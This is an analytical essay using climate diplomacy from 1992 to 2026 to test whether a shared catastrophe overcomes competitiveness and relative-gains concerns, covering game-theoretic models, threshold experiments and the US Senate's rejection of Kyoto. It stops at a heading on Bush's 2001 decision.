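# Climate Change as a Test of Whether Shared Catastrophe Overcomes Competitiveness Concerns

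## What does it mean to test whether a shared danger outweighs competition?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting shifts in weather, sea level and growing conditions. Its main cause is carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal, oil and gas. Governments have formally treated it as a common danger since 1992, when they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The convention's objective is to hold greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Since then, governments have met at annual conferences, or COPs, and concluded two major agreements, at Kyoto and Paris. A recurring complaint has been that a country that limits its emissions will lose ground to competitors that do not.

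That history can be used to test the hypothesis that states which recognise a common catastrophe will stop letting rivalry decide what they agree to. The result also matters for other dangers that rivals share, including those from advanced artificial intelligence.

The hypothesis applies only where states recognise the catastrophe, and in the early years they did so only in part. Sprinz, Luterbacher and colleagues, in *International Relations and Global Climate Change* (1996), wrote of "substantial, although declining" uncertainty about the mechanisms of warming, and noted a suggestion that some regions might benefit from it. If governments let rivalry decide their policy, that is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis if they never quite believed in the danger.

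### Why greenhouse gases are everyone's problem

Winds mix greenhouse gases through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne of CO2 from Ohio warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne from Dhaka. Sprinz and colleagues point out that a country's emissions therefore have no fixed relation to the harm it suffers. No one can exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate for not helping to pay for them.

The gases also pile up. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of economic models of climate treaties, writes the process as a simple equation:

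Gₜ = q · Gₜ₋₁ + (the emissions of all countries in period t)

Here G is the stock of greenhouse gas humans have added to the air, and q is the share of that stock that survives from one period to the next. Methane lasts about a decade, so its q is well below 1 and the stock soon falls if emissions fall. CO2 persists for thousands of years (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026, *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*), so its q is close to 1. If the world halved its CO2 emissions, it would still add to the warming every year, but more slowly. The concentration of CO2 is now 54% above its pre-industrial level, according to the Global Carbon Project's annual assessment, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*.

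Harm lags behind emissions because oceans take decades to warm through and ice sheets take centuries to melt. A government that cuts emissions pays now, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and people not yet born.

Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $100 of damage, spread evenly over ten countries. A country that cuts a tonne saves itself $10, so it will pay up to $10 to do so, even though the world would gain from any cut that costs less than $100. Harstad adds that the incentive to cut is weaker still when countries anticipate how others will respond. A country may emit more today because a larger stock of CO2 in the atmosphere will push the others to cut harder later, and it may hold back on clean technology for the same reason.

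### Three worries behind one word

Politicians who say that a climate agreement threatens their country's "competitiveness" may have quite different things in mind.

The narrowest is the loss of industry. From here on, "competitiveness concern" means only the fear that a country's firms will lose sales, investment or jobs to foreign rivals that do not bear the same policy costs. It matters little which country the rival is in, since a Mexican or South Korean steel mill can take an order from an American one just as a Chinese mill can. If this fear drives policy, opposition should be loudest in industries that use a lot of energy and trade heavily, such as steel, aluminium and chemicals. It should soften when those industries receive exemptions, or when the government puts a charge on imports to match the carbon price at home (a border carbon adjustment). Measurements of carbon leakage, the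 rise in emissions abroad that a policy at home causes, can show whether the fear is well founded, but not whether governments acted on it, because mistaken fears also influence votes.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint while not restraining oneself. It can occur without trade or hostility between countries, since even a country with no steel mills and no enemies would prefer that others cut emissions. The signs of free-riding are reluctance among states that hardly compete with one another, pledges that depend on what others pledge, and treaties that have many members but require little of them. Theory predicts something similar. In one standard version of the model that Harstad reviews, no more than three countries join a treaty that requires real effort, while less demanding treaties attract more members.

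States may also worry about power. Relative gains are what one state gets from a deal compared with another, and a state that cares about them may refuse a deal that benefits it because a rival benefits more. Formal models show when such a refusal makes sense. The worry is about a particular country, so good evidence for it, which is rare in any field, would be a government that rejects terms it admits are profitable, keeps objecting after it has secured compensation for its industries and proof that the other side is complying, and yet accepts similar terms from an ally.

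In practice, a leader can express all of these concerns in one sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *Status of the Copenhagen Climate Change Negotiations* (2009) lists three reasons President George W. Bush gave for taking the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol in 2001: uncertain science, the potentially high cost of cutting emissions, and the lack of commitments from developing countries. The last reason could come from someone worried about factories moving to Guangdong, someone who resented paying for a benefit that China would enjoy free, or someone who feared a stronger China. It could also be cover for a distributive conflict within the United States between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of leaders' motives, and it is more informative to look at what leaders do once one of these fears has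 been addressed.

### The record from 1992 to 2026

- **1992:** Governments adopt the UNFCCC, which contains few numerical commitments and no penalties.
- **1997:** The Kyoto Protocol sets binding emission targets, but only for the industrialised countries on the UNFCCC's Annex I list.
- **2001:** President Bush announces that the United States will not join Kyoto.
- **2005:** Kyoto enters into force without the United States.
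- **2007:** The Bali Action Plan opens talks on a wider deal that would include the United States and developing countries.
- **2009:** The Copenhagen conference ends with a political accord and no treaty.
- **2014:** Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announce national climate targets.
- **2015:** Governments adopt the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own pledge.
- **2020:** The United States leaves the Paris Agreement.
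- **2021:** The United States rejoins it.
- **2025:** President Trump orders a second withdrawal from Paris.
- **January 2026:** The United States announces plans to leave the UNFCCC itself.
- **November 2026:** COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ends without its main political agreement.

The last entry suggests that not every failure is a product of US–China rivalry. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", whose text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* for insisting on the fossil-fuel wording when many developing countries would have accepted the pact as it stood. In both accounts, the main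 dispute was over how much to promise and who should pay, though Chatterjee and Kung also report complaints from developing countries about a trade measure, the EU's border carbon adjustment.

### How much the United States and China emit

China and the United States have swapped places in annual CO2 emissions since Kyoto. The annual figures below come from the *2025 report* (2025) of EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database. Its table has no column for 1997, so the nearest year, 2000, stands in for it. China's cumulative figures and the 2022 cumulative figure for the United States come from HolonIQ's *Share of global cumulative CO₂ emissions in select countries, 1750-2022* (2023), which uses Global Carbon Budget data. All rows cover CO2 from fossil fuels and industry and exclude land use.

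| Measure | US, 2000 | US, latest | China, 2000 | China, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the year's emissions | 23% | 12% (2024) | 14% | 33% (2024) |
| Share of all emissions since 1750 | about 29% | 24% (2022) | 7% | 15% (2022) |
| Tonnes per person per year | about 21 | about 14 (2024) | about 3 | about 9 (2024) |

The per-person figures are EDGAR's national totals divided by population, roughly 282 million for the United States and 1.26 billion for China in 2000, and 340 million and 1.41 billion in 2024. The American cumulative share for 2000 is an estimate, made by subtracting the annual emissions of the following two decades from the 2022 totals.

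More recent figures look similar. *Global carbon budget*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, attributes 32% of fossil emissions in 2026 to China and 13% to the United States.

At the time of Kyoto, the United States was the largest emitter by every measure in the table. China now emits nearly three times as much in a year, but the United States remains ahead on the other two measures. Adding land use does not change the order. Evans (2026), in *World’s biggest historic polluter*, counts 542 billion tonnes of CO2 from the United States since 1850 and 336 billion from China. Per current resident, the American total is about seven times the Chinese one.

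Developed countries' measured share of emissions can vary widely depending on which gases, sources and years are counted. Beynon and colleagues find that Annex I countries account for 62% of CO2 since 1850 if land use is left out, about half of all greenhouse gases if it is included, and only 36–39% of all greenhouse gases if the count starts in 1990. Each side can therefore cite a defensible figure, and developing countries based an argument about fairness on theirs.

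The annual row matters most for the hypothesis. In 1997, a treaty that left China out still covered most of the problem. By the time of Copenhagen, no treaty could work without China, which had also become a much more serious competitor, so the need for cooperation and the reasons for rivalry had grown together.

### What would count as passing

The lowest standard is that rivals reach any agreement at all, and climate diplomacy meets it. By 2009, 192 countries had ratified the UNFCCC, and even at Antalya governments settled 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But states sign agreements that require little of them whether or not they fear a catastrophe, so meeting this standard is weak evidence that shared danger outweighs competition.

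A stricter standard is that rivals accept the same kind of limit, so that neither can complain that the other has an advantage. Climate agreements come close to failing this standard by design. The UNFCCC rests on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), the principle that all states must act on climate change but not equally, and Kyoto turned that principle into binding targets for one group of countries and none for the other. But equality is a doubtful measure of whether countries have put rivalry aside, because two countries with very different incomes and histories might do so and still agree on unequal burdens. The standard is still useful for judging whether an arrangement could survive politically in the country with the heavier burden.

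The climate standard is whether emissions fall by enough, and so far they have not. In EDGAR's data, fossil CO2 emissions rose by 75% between 1990 and 2024. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that total CO2 emissions, including land use, will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. Getting from there to zero by 2050 would require cutting annual emissions by about 1.8 billion tonnes every year. Growth has slowed from 1.7% a year in the decade before last to 0.3% in the past decade, which is real progress, but emissions have not begun a sustained decline.

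Even a fall in emissions would not necessarily show that countries had put the shared danger ahead of competition. In EDGAR's data, which run to 2024, global greenhouse gas emissions have fallen in only two years of this century, in 2009 because of a financial crisis and in 2020 because of a pandemic. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has cut oil use. It also finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and that half of the emissions these technologies avoid worldwide are avoided in China. Countries may well build solar farms because they are cheap, or to dominate the market for them. Emissions could then fall far enough to matter while rivalry continued, or even because of it.

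So besides requiring emissions to fall by enough, the third standard must require them to fall further than they would have if each country had simply followed its own interest. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the motives behind each refusal and concession matter a great deal.

Climate change is a single case, which limits what it can show about whether a shared danger outweighs competition. Harstad counts Kyoto and Paris as the only two global climate agreements and calls them "two data points", too few to learn much from without theory. The danger was present throughout, so nobody can compare years with it to years without it. China's economy, the price of clean energy and the party in the White House also changed, often at the same time.

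Comparing countries can help show how much competition mattered. The EU faced the same warming and the same Chinese competitors as the United States but accepted Kyoto's targets, which suggests that competition from China cannot fully explain why the United States did not. Strong claims are also easier to refute than weak ones. One clear counterexample would disprove the claim that shared danger always overrides rivalry. A disappointing result on climate is still compatible with the claim that shared danger merely makes cooperation more likely, because the slowness of the harm may be as much to blame as the strength of the rivalry.

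## When should two rivals accept a deal that helps one of them more?

Economists and political scientists often study this question with small games, in which each player picks an action and the result depends on everyone's choices. In an invented example, states A and B can each cut emissions or carry on as before. Cutting lowers A's payoff by 5 and B's by 4. Each cut also slows warming a little, which raises each state's payoff by 3. If both cut, there is also a probability p that they escape a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 10. If only one cuts, they cannot escape it.

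The table shows what each state gains or loses compared with neither cutting.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A: 1 + 10p; B: 2 + 10p | A: −2; B: 3 |
| **A does not cut** | A: 3; B: −1 | A: 0; B: 0 |

If both cut, B always comes out 1 ahead, because its cuts are cheaper.

### One table, two games

Suppose first that p is zero, so there is no catastrophe to escape. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 3 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A loses 2 by cutting and nothing by not cutting. A is better off not cutting whatever B does, and so is B whatever A does. Neither cuts, and both end up with 0, although both would have gained from the deal. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of free-riding.

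Now suppose p is 1. A gets 11 if both cut, but only 3 if it cheats while B cuts. A now wants to cut if B does, though it still does not want to cut alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. It has two stable outcomes, in which either both states cut or neither does, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

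Researchers disagree about which game fits climate change. Brumme and Rübbelke (2023), in *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy*, apply the prisoner's dilemma to small countries whose own cuts barely affect total emissions, and the stag hunt to problems that only a minimum number of participants can solve. Large emitters may instead face a game of chicken, in which each would rather act alone than let disaster happen but hopes the other will act first. A and B are not playing chicken, because acting alone costs each of them more than the 3 it would gain.

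Harstad shows that the threat of ending cooperation for good can deter cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma, if countries face it every year and care enough about the future. With p at zero, A gets 1 every year if it keeps the deal, or 3 once and nothing afterwards if it cheats. It keeps the deal if it values a payoff next year at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff today. For B, one-third is enough. The threat works less well if cheating takes a long time to detect, because the cheat keeps benefiting until it is caught.

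### When a state minds the gap

So far A and B have cared only about their own payoffs. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that real states cannot afford to ignore relative gains. With no authority above them to protect them, they distrust one another and try above all to stop others from gaining on them. Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between them. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. If k is 1, each unit of the rival's lead cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

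If both states in the example cut, A's payoff is 1 + 10p and B is 1 ahead, so U is 1 + 10p − k. If A cheats while B cuts, A gets 3 and B gets −1. A is then 4 ahead, and U is 3 + 4k. A keeps the deal only if

1 + 10p − k ≥ 3 + 4k, which simplifies to k ≤ 2p − 0.4.

When escape is certain (p = 1), A keeps the deal as long as k is no more than 1.6. At p = 0.5, the limit drops to 0.6. Below p = 0.2, A cheats even if k is 0, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma for A regardless of rivalry. B's limit is higher, at 2.5p − 0.25, so A is more likely to break the deal.

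A is tempted to break the deal mainly because cheating would put it 4 ahead, and much less because the deal leaves it 1 behind. This result assumes that A enjoys a lead as much as it dislikes falling behind, whereas Grieco thought gaps in the rival's favour mattered more. If A minds only falling behind, the condition becomes k ≤ 10p − 2. The limit on k is then 8 at p = 1 and 3 at p = 0.5, so a purely defensive state can strongly dislike its rival's lead and still keep the deal. The limit still falls to zero at p = 0.2, as before.

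Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that Grieco's formula allows some deals that his verbal account rules out. Suppose a state would get 25 from a deal and its partner 60. On Grieco's verbal account, the state refuses because the partner gains more. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts.

Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance, but join anyway because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A climate catastrophe could have the same effect as that enemy. In the example, A prefers the deal to no deal as long as k is at most 1 + 10p, which is 11 when escape is certain.

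That limit is much higher than the 1.6 at which A starts to cheat. A state with k at 3 would prefer a treaty to no treaty, but would break it once the other side complied. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, separates the temptation to stay out of an agreement from the temptation to join and not comply, and notes that most models include only one of them. The temptation to join and not comply is a further reason not to infer much from a long list of signatories.

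### Does the rival's gain matter in practice?

Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) is one of the best-known replies to Grieco. Snidal accepted that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and even less as the number of competing states grows.

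The effect of the number of states is easiest to see in a deal that benefits only the states that sign it. Suppose A and B are two of ten equal states, and a trade deal between them would give A 1 unit and B 2. By signing, A falls 1 unit behind B but moves 1 ahead of the other eight. If A refuses, B may sign with one of those eight instead.

That arithmetic does not fully apply to climate, because states that do nothing benefit too. An outsider in the example would gain 3 from each cut without making any itself. If every other state is cutting, A improves its position relative to each of them by 5 when it cheats, however many there are, because it alone avoids the burden of cutting. Snidal also allowed that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are far more important than the rest. The United States and China emit so much of the world's CO2 that climate diplomacy may be closer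 to the two-state case than a treaty with nearly 200 members suggests.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked what determines k. Powell's states care only about how well they do themselves, but a stronger rival might attack them. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, a state has to worry that its partner will use today's gains to build military strength, and cooperation breaks down. If the losses are too high for war to be worth starting, the gap in gains stops mattering, although the states' goals have not changed. On this view, k depends on the subject of the deal and on the military situation. A looser emission limit for a rival would be far less worrying than a deal that left it with more missiles, because the limit only gives the rival some extra income, which is a slow and indirect route to military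 strength.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had assumed the problem away and that Powell had overlooked other reasons to care about gaps in gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. After this exchange, they still disagreed mostly about how often the conditions for worrying about relative gains arise.

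Some disputes over shares can be explained without this theory. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, uses the example of India and China to argue that dividing up a good is always a relative matter. The same holds for any fixed limit on global emissions, since every tonne allotted to China leaves less for other countries. Even a state with k at 0 would fight for a bigger allowance, so hard bargaining over who cuts how much is poor evidence that either side fears the other's strength.

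### Why certainty matters as well as size

In the example, the size of the catastrophe and the probability p of escaping it affect A's choice only through their product. A certain escape from a loss of 10 has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of escaping a loss of 100. A government can therefore believe that a climate catastrophe would be enormous and still have little reason to keep an agreement if it doubts that the catastrophe is coming or that the agreed cuts would prevent it. Either doubt lowers p, and real disputes over the science concern both.

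A also has to judge whether B will do its part. If A thinks B will cut with probability r, A should cut only if

r ≥ (0.2 + 0.5k) / p.

A state that cares only about its own payoff needs to be 20% confident in B when p is 1, but 40% confident when p is 0.5. If k is 1, the confidence needed when p is 1 rises to 70%. Rivalry thus raises the trust a deal needs, and rivals usually trust each other less to begin with.

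The example simplifies by assuming that A and B either cut emissions or do not. Real governments can always do slightly less than they promised, and whether that matters depends on how precisely they know where the danger begins.

### Testing the theory with students' money

Milinski and colleagues (2008) devised an early laboratory version of the problem, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes in detail. Each person in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

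Most groups failed, including about half of those facing a 90% risk. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group succeeded. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Giving up was therefore sensible at a 10% risk, but at 90% it was a poor choice that the failing groups could not organise themselves to avoid.

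Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked which kind of uncertainty harms cooperation. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05, less than even the cheaper chips cost the buyer, so these payoffs alone would create a prisoner's dilemma. But if the group's contributions fell below a threshold, each member lost a further sum. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made pledges, but neither was binding.

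With a known threshold of 150 chips and a known loss of €15, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. Each of the other two failed because a single player fell far short of a pledge. All ten groups succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, with or without an uncertain loss, 16 were sure to suffer the loss. The other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it, and all four did.

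The reason is that a player loses far more by holding back a chip when the threshold is known. If the group is exactly on course for a known threshold of 150, a player who holds back a €1 chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is heading for a safe 200, holding back one chip raises the risk by one percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid, and saves €1. Every player can make the same calculation, so the group's total falls.

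Groups of students facing an uncertain threshold proposed a higher average target than groups that knew the threshold (166 chips compared with 152), but contributed about half as much on average (77 chips compared with 151). Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel in the Copenhagen conference, where governments endorsed a 2°C limit but offered pledges too small to meet it.

By the same reasoning, players should cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than X / (c − b), where X is the loss, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is the amount a chip pays each player. With X at €15, c at €1 and b at €0.05, the cutoff is 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by comparing five ranges, with 100 students in each.

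| Threshold, in chips | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break comes between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicts. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to be the same data, so only the middle three rows add new evidence.

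The formula also makes the size of the danger relevant again, because a larger loss moves the dividing line outwards. For cooperation to survive a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be €95 instead of €15. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research that puts a critical threshold for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of CO2. That range is wide, but the loss would be vast too, and they leave it to further research to estimate which side of the line the real climate falls on.

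### Do the results hold up?

Later work supports the main finding, though less starkly. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached that sum, compared with 30% when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

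Some of that difference arose because the range was so wide that a group did best by contributing about $107 and accepting the remaining risk, not because its members failed to cooperate. The groups contributed $101 on average. They cooperated much better than the Magdeburg students had, but still faced that risk.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups an early warning halfway through, as climate scientists might if they detected an approaching tipping point. When the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, 40% of groups reached $120, compared with 30% without a warning. When it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% did, although with only ten groups in each condition this improvement could be chance. Only 20% of the groups that received the more precise warning contributed the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

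A known threshold also leaves open who should pay. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* points out that any set of contributions that exactly meets the threshold is the best outcome for the group, however unfair. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three "poor" players pay the maximum in the early rounds and three "rich" players pay nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich still paid much less. Groups did far better when players could announce pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them.

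### How far can students stand for states?

The players' age and occupation may be the smallest problem. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports on a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers, who have practical experience of depleting a shared stock. On average, they kept cooperating when they faced thresholds.

A more important difference is that a student decides alone. Finus observes that almost all models of environmental treaties treat a country as a single player and ignore its internal politics, and most of the experiments do the same. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) partly addressed this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but three volunteers are much simpler than a legislature with coal-mining districts. The students also faced their loss within the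 session, while a government that cuts emissions today is mostly protecting people who cannot yet vote. Finally, the students knew the exact range and odds of the threshold, which nobody knows for the climate.

Some of the differences could mean that students cooperate more readily than states. Many of the Magdeburg students contributed all their cheap chips even though it was in their self-interest to contribute none, and Harstad doubts that such goodwill is as visible in international policy as in daily life. Other differences could make states more cooperative, since governments negotiate for years and can punish one another through trade, while the students played for real only once. The absolute success rates are therefore a poor guide to how states would do. The contrast between known and unknown thresholds is more likely to apply to states, because it follows from the incentives and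 similar people played under both conditions.

The experiments provide little evidence on Grieco's question. The players were anonymous and had no reason to fear what others would do with their winnings, so k, the sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, was probably close to zero. The experiments show that fear of a catastrophe can overcome free-riding when people know where the danger begins, but two governments that also fear each other would need a more certain or larger danger to cooperate. Field evidence is needed to determine how much governments' fear of each other has influenced real climate policy.

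## Why did the United States reject the Kyoto Protocol?

The American rejection of Kyoto offers some of that evidence, because senators explained their reasons at length in public debate. In 1995, the members of the UNFCCC agreed in the Berlin Mandate to negotiate new limits for Annex I countries and none for developing countries. The US Senate responded on 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference ended, with a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

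The Byrd–Hagel resolution had no legal force. But a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president could hardly ignore it. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators advised against signing any agreement that would do either of two things:

- set new emission limits for Annex I countries, unless it also set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries "within the same compliance period"; or
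- cause serious harm to the US economy.

The preamble lists the harms that concerned senators: job losses, trade disadvantages, and higher energy and consumer costs. The resolution had 65 sponsors, including Byrd (45 Republicans and 20 Democrats), and passed 95 to 0, with five senators absent. Thirty-three of the senators who voted for it had not sponsored it.

### Which rivals and which industries?

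In the floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), senators named the countries whose competition they feared. Hagel listed China, Mexico, South Korea, India and Singapore, and others added Brazil and Indonesia. Several speakers relied on a draft study by the Argonne National Laboratory for the Department of Energy. It covered six industries (oil refining, chemicals, paper, steel, aluminium and cement) and concluded that limits would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty. Frank Murkowski of Alaska cited its more alarming projections, that steel production could fall by 30%, with 100,000 jobs lost, and that every primary aluminium plant in the country could close by 2010.

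This narrow concern about competitiveness extended to allies. European governments wanted to share a single target, so that Portugal could raise its emissions by 40% while Belgium cut its own by 10%. John Kerry of Massachusetts complained that this would put American industry at a disadvantage unless the United States could also trade emissions with other countries, and Byrd agreed. John Chafee of Rhode Island pointed out that the United States exported more than ten times as much to the European Union as to China.

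Senators showed little sign of concern about relative gains. Byrd came closest in June, when he told a Senate subcommittee that China might expect to benefit from a treaty that exempted it, because Western industries might relocate there (Congressional Record, 1997). But nobody in the July debate warned that China would turn such gains into military strength. When Hagel raised national security, he was worried about limits on the fuel American forces burn.

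Many senators also argued that a treaty without China would not work. Byrd compared the world to a boat in which rich countries plugged holes while poor countries drilled new ones. He expected China to overtake the United States in carbon emissions by 2015, and it did so around 2006. This argument would hold even if the United States and China did not trade.

Senators also described losses that had nothing to do with foreign competition. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky spoke of 25,000 jobs tied to coal, and Pat Roberts of Kansas warned farmers about the price of diesel and fertiliser. If American power stations switch from coal to gas, a Kentucky miner loses work whether or not China has an emissions target, so binding China would have helped miners much less than steelworkers, who compete with foreign producers.

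### What Kyoto required, and what Clinton did with it

Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It set emissions targets only for Annex I countries, and the US target was to average 7% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's independent statistical agency, expected US carbon emissions from energy to be 34% above the 1990 level by 2010, so meeting the target entirely by cutting those emissions would have meant reducing them by about 30% from the expected level.

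The protocol let countries meet part of their targets without cutting emissions at home. A country could buy unused allowances from another country with a target, such as Russia, whose emissions had collapsed along with its economy. It could also earn credit by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad. But negotiators left the detailed rules for later meetings.

Kyoto failed the first of the Senate's conditions. President Clinton had called in October 1997 for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. The next day, in a speech in the Congressional Record (1997), Hagel complained that an American negotiator in Bonn was describing the US proposal as imposing no new substantive commitments on those countries for the time being. The administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but said it would not send it to the Senate until key developing countries agreed to participate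 meaningfully. They did not agree to terms the Senate was likely to accept, and Clinton left office without submitting the protocol.

Signing signaled that the United States was still interested while negotiators worked out the trading rules, but it did not commit the country to its target. The rules mattered a great deal to Washington because the cost of the treaty depended on them.

### Would it have cost $12 billion a year or $397 billion?

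When the Senate voted in 1997, it had no official estimate of the cost. The administration had spent more than a year on an economic study and then abandoned it. Senators used other figures instead. In an article that Hagel put into the record, the politician Jack Kemp predicted 250,000 lost jobs. Several speakers quoted an estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million from the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of as many as 600,000 a year.

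Some speakers also handled their figures loosely. Kemp cited an estimate by Charles River Associates, a consultancy, that the administration's plans would reduce GDP by 3.3%. Hagel, citing the same firm, spoke of a reduction in economic growth of 1% a year, rising to 3%. If growth had been one percentage point slower every year from 1997 to 2010, the economy would have been about 12% smaller by the end. Hagel probably meant that GDP itself would be 1% to 3% lower, so his wording made the predicted loss sound several times larger.

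Yellen (1998), chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Congress in *The Economic Impact of Kyoto* that net costs were "likely to be small", provided that the cuts were efficient and later negotiations went well. That July, the White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998) set out the case in detail, again relying on the protocol's flexible rules. *The Real Cost of the Kyoto Protocol*, by FreedomWorks, a group opposed to the treaty, gives the administration's estimate as $12 billion a year.

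In October, the Energy Information Administration estimated that the protocol would cost between $13 billion and $397 billion in 2010, in 1992 dollars. The economist David Montgomery, whose criticism of the White House appears in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Kyoto's costs*, gave an estimate within that range.

| Estimate (1998) | Main assumption | Price per ton of carbon | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
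| White House | The US buys most of its cuts abroad | $14–23 | about $12 billion |
| Montgomery | Trading is more restricted | over $170 if the US cannot buy credits | over $100 billion |
| EIA, highest case | The US makes its cuts at home | $348 | $397 billion (4.2% of GDP) |

These prices are per ton of carbon. Carbon makes up a little over a quarter of CO2's weight, so $348 per ton of carbon equals about $95 per ton of CO2.

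The highest cost estimate is about 30 times the lowest, mainly because the forecasters made different assumptions about emissions trading. In the Cato Institute's *The Costs of Reducing Carbon Emissions*, Peter VanDoren, a critic of the treaty, explains that the White House estimate was low because it assumed the United States would make few of the cuts itself, not because it assumed a rapid switch to clean technology. Jay Hakes, head of the Energy Information Administration, told Congress that nobody yet knew how much of the target the country could meet by buying emission reductions abroad or cutting gases other than CO2 (*Statement of Jay Hakes*, 1998).

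The cost of meeting the target depended heavily on the price of allowances. The EIA expected 1,803 million tons of carbon from American energy use in 2010, about 550 million tons above a target of 7% below 1990 levels. By a rough calculation, buying allowances for the whole gap would cost $8 billion to $13 billion a year at $14 to $23 a ton, close to the White House figure. At $348 a ton, it would cost about $190 billion a year, not counting the wider economic disruption from such a jump in energy prices.

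Much of that disruption would have been temporary. Even the EIA's forecasts put GDP in 2020 only 0.2% to 0.8% below its level without the cuts. The worst case was therefore a severe shock around 2010, not a permanent loss of 4% of national income. Opponents preferred the 2010 figures. The Heritage Foundation's *The Department of Energy's Report on the Impact of Kyoto* said petrol could rise by 66 cents a gallon, to $1.91. Industry groups had also partly funded the work by Charles River Associates and another forecaster, WEFA, as the EIA's *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* acknowledges.

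A senator who wanted a treaty to meet the second condition therefore had good reason to support emissions trading. Byrd called it a tool worth exploring, but Hagel told the Senate that he opposed it in any form.

### What Bush rejected in March 2001

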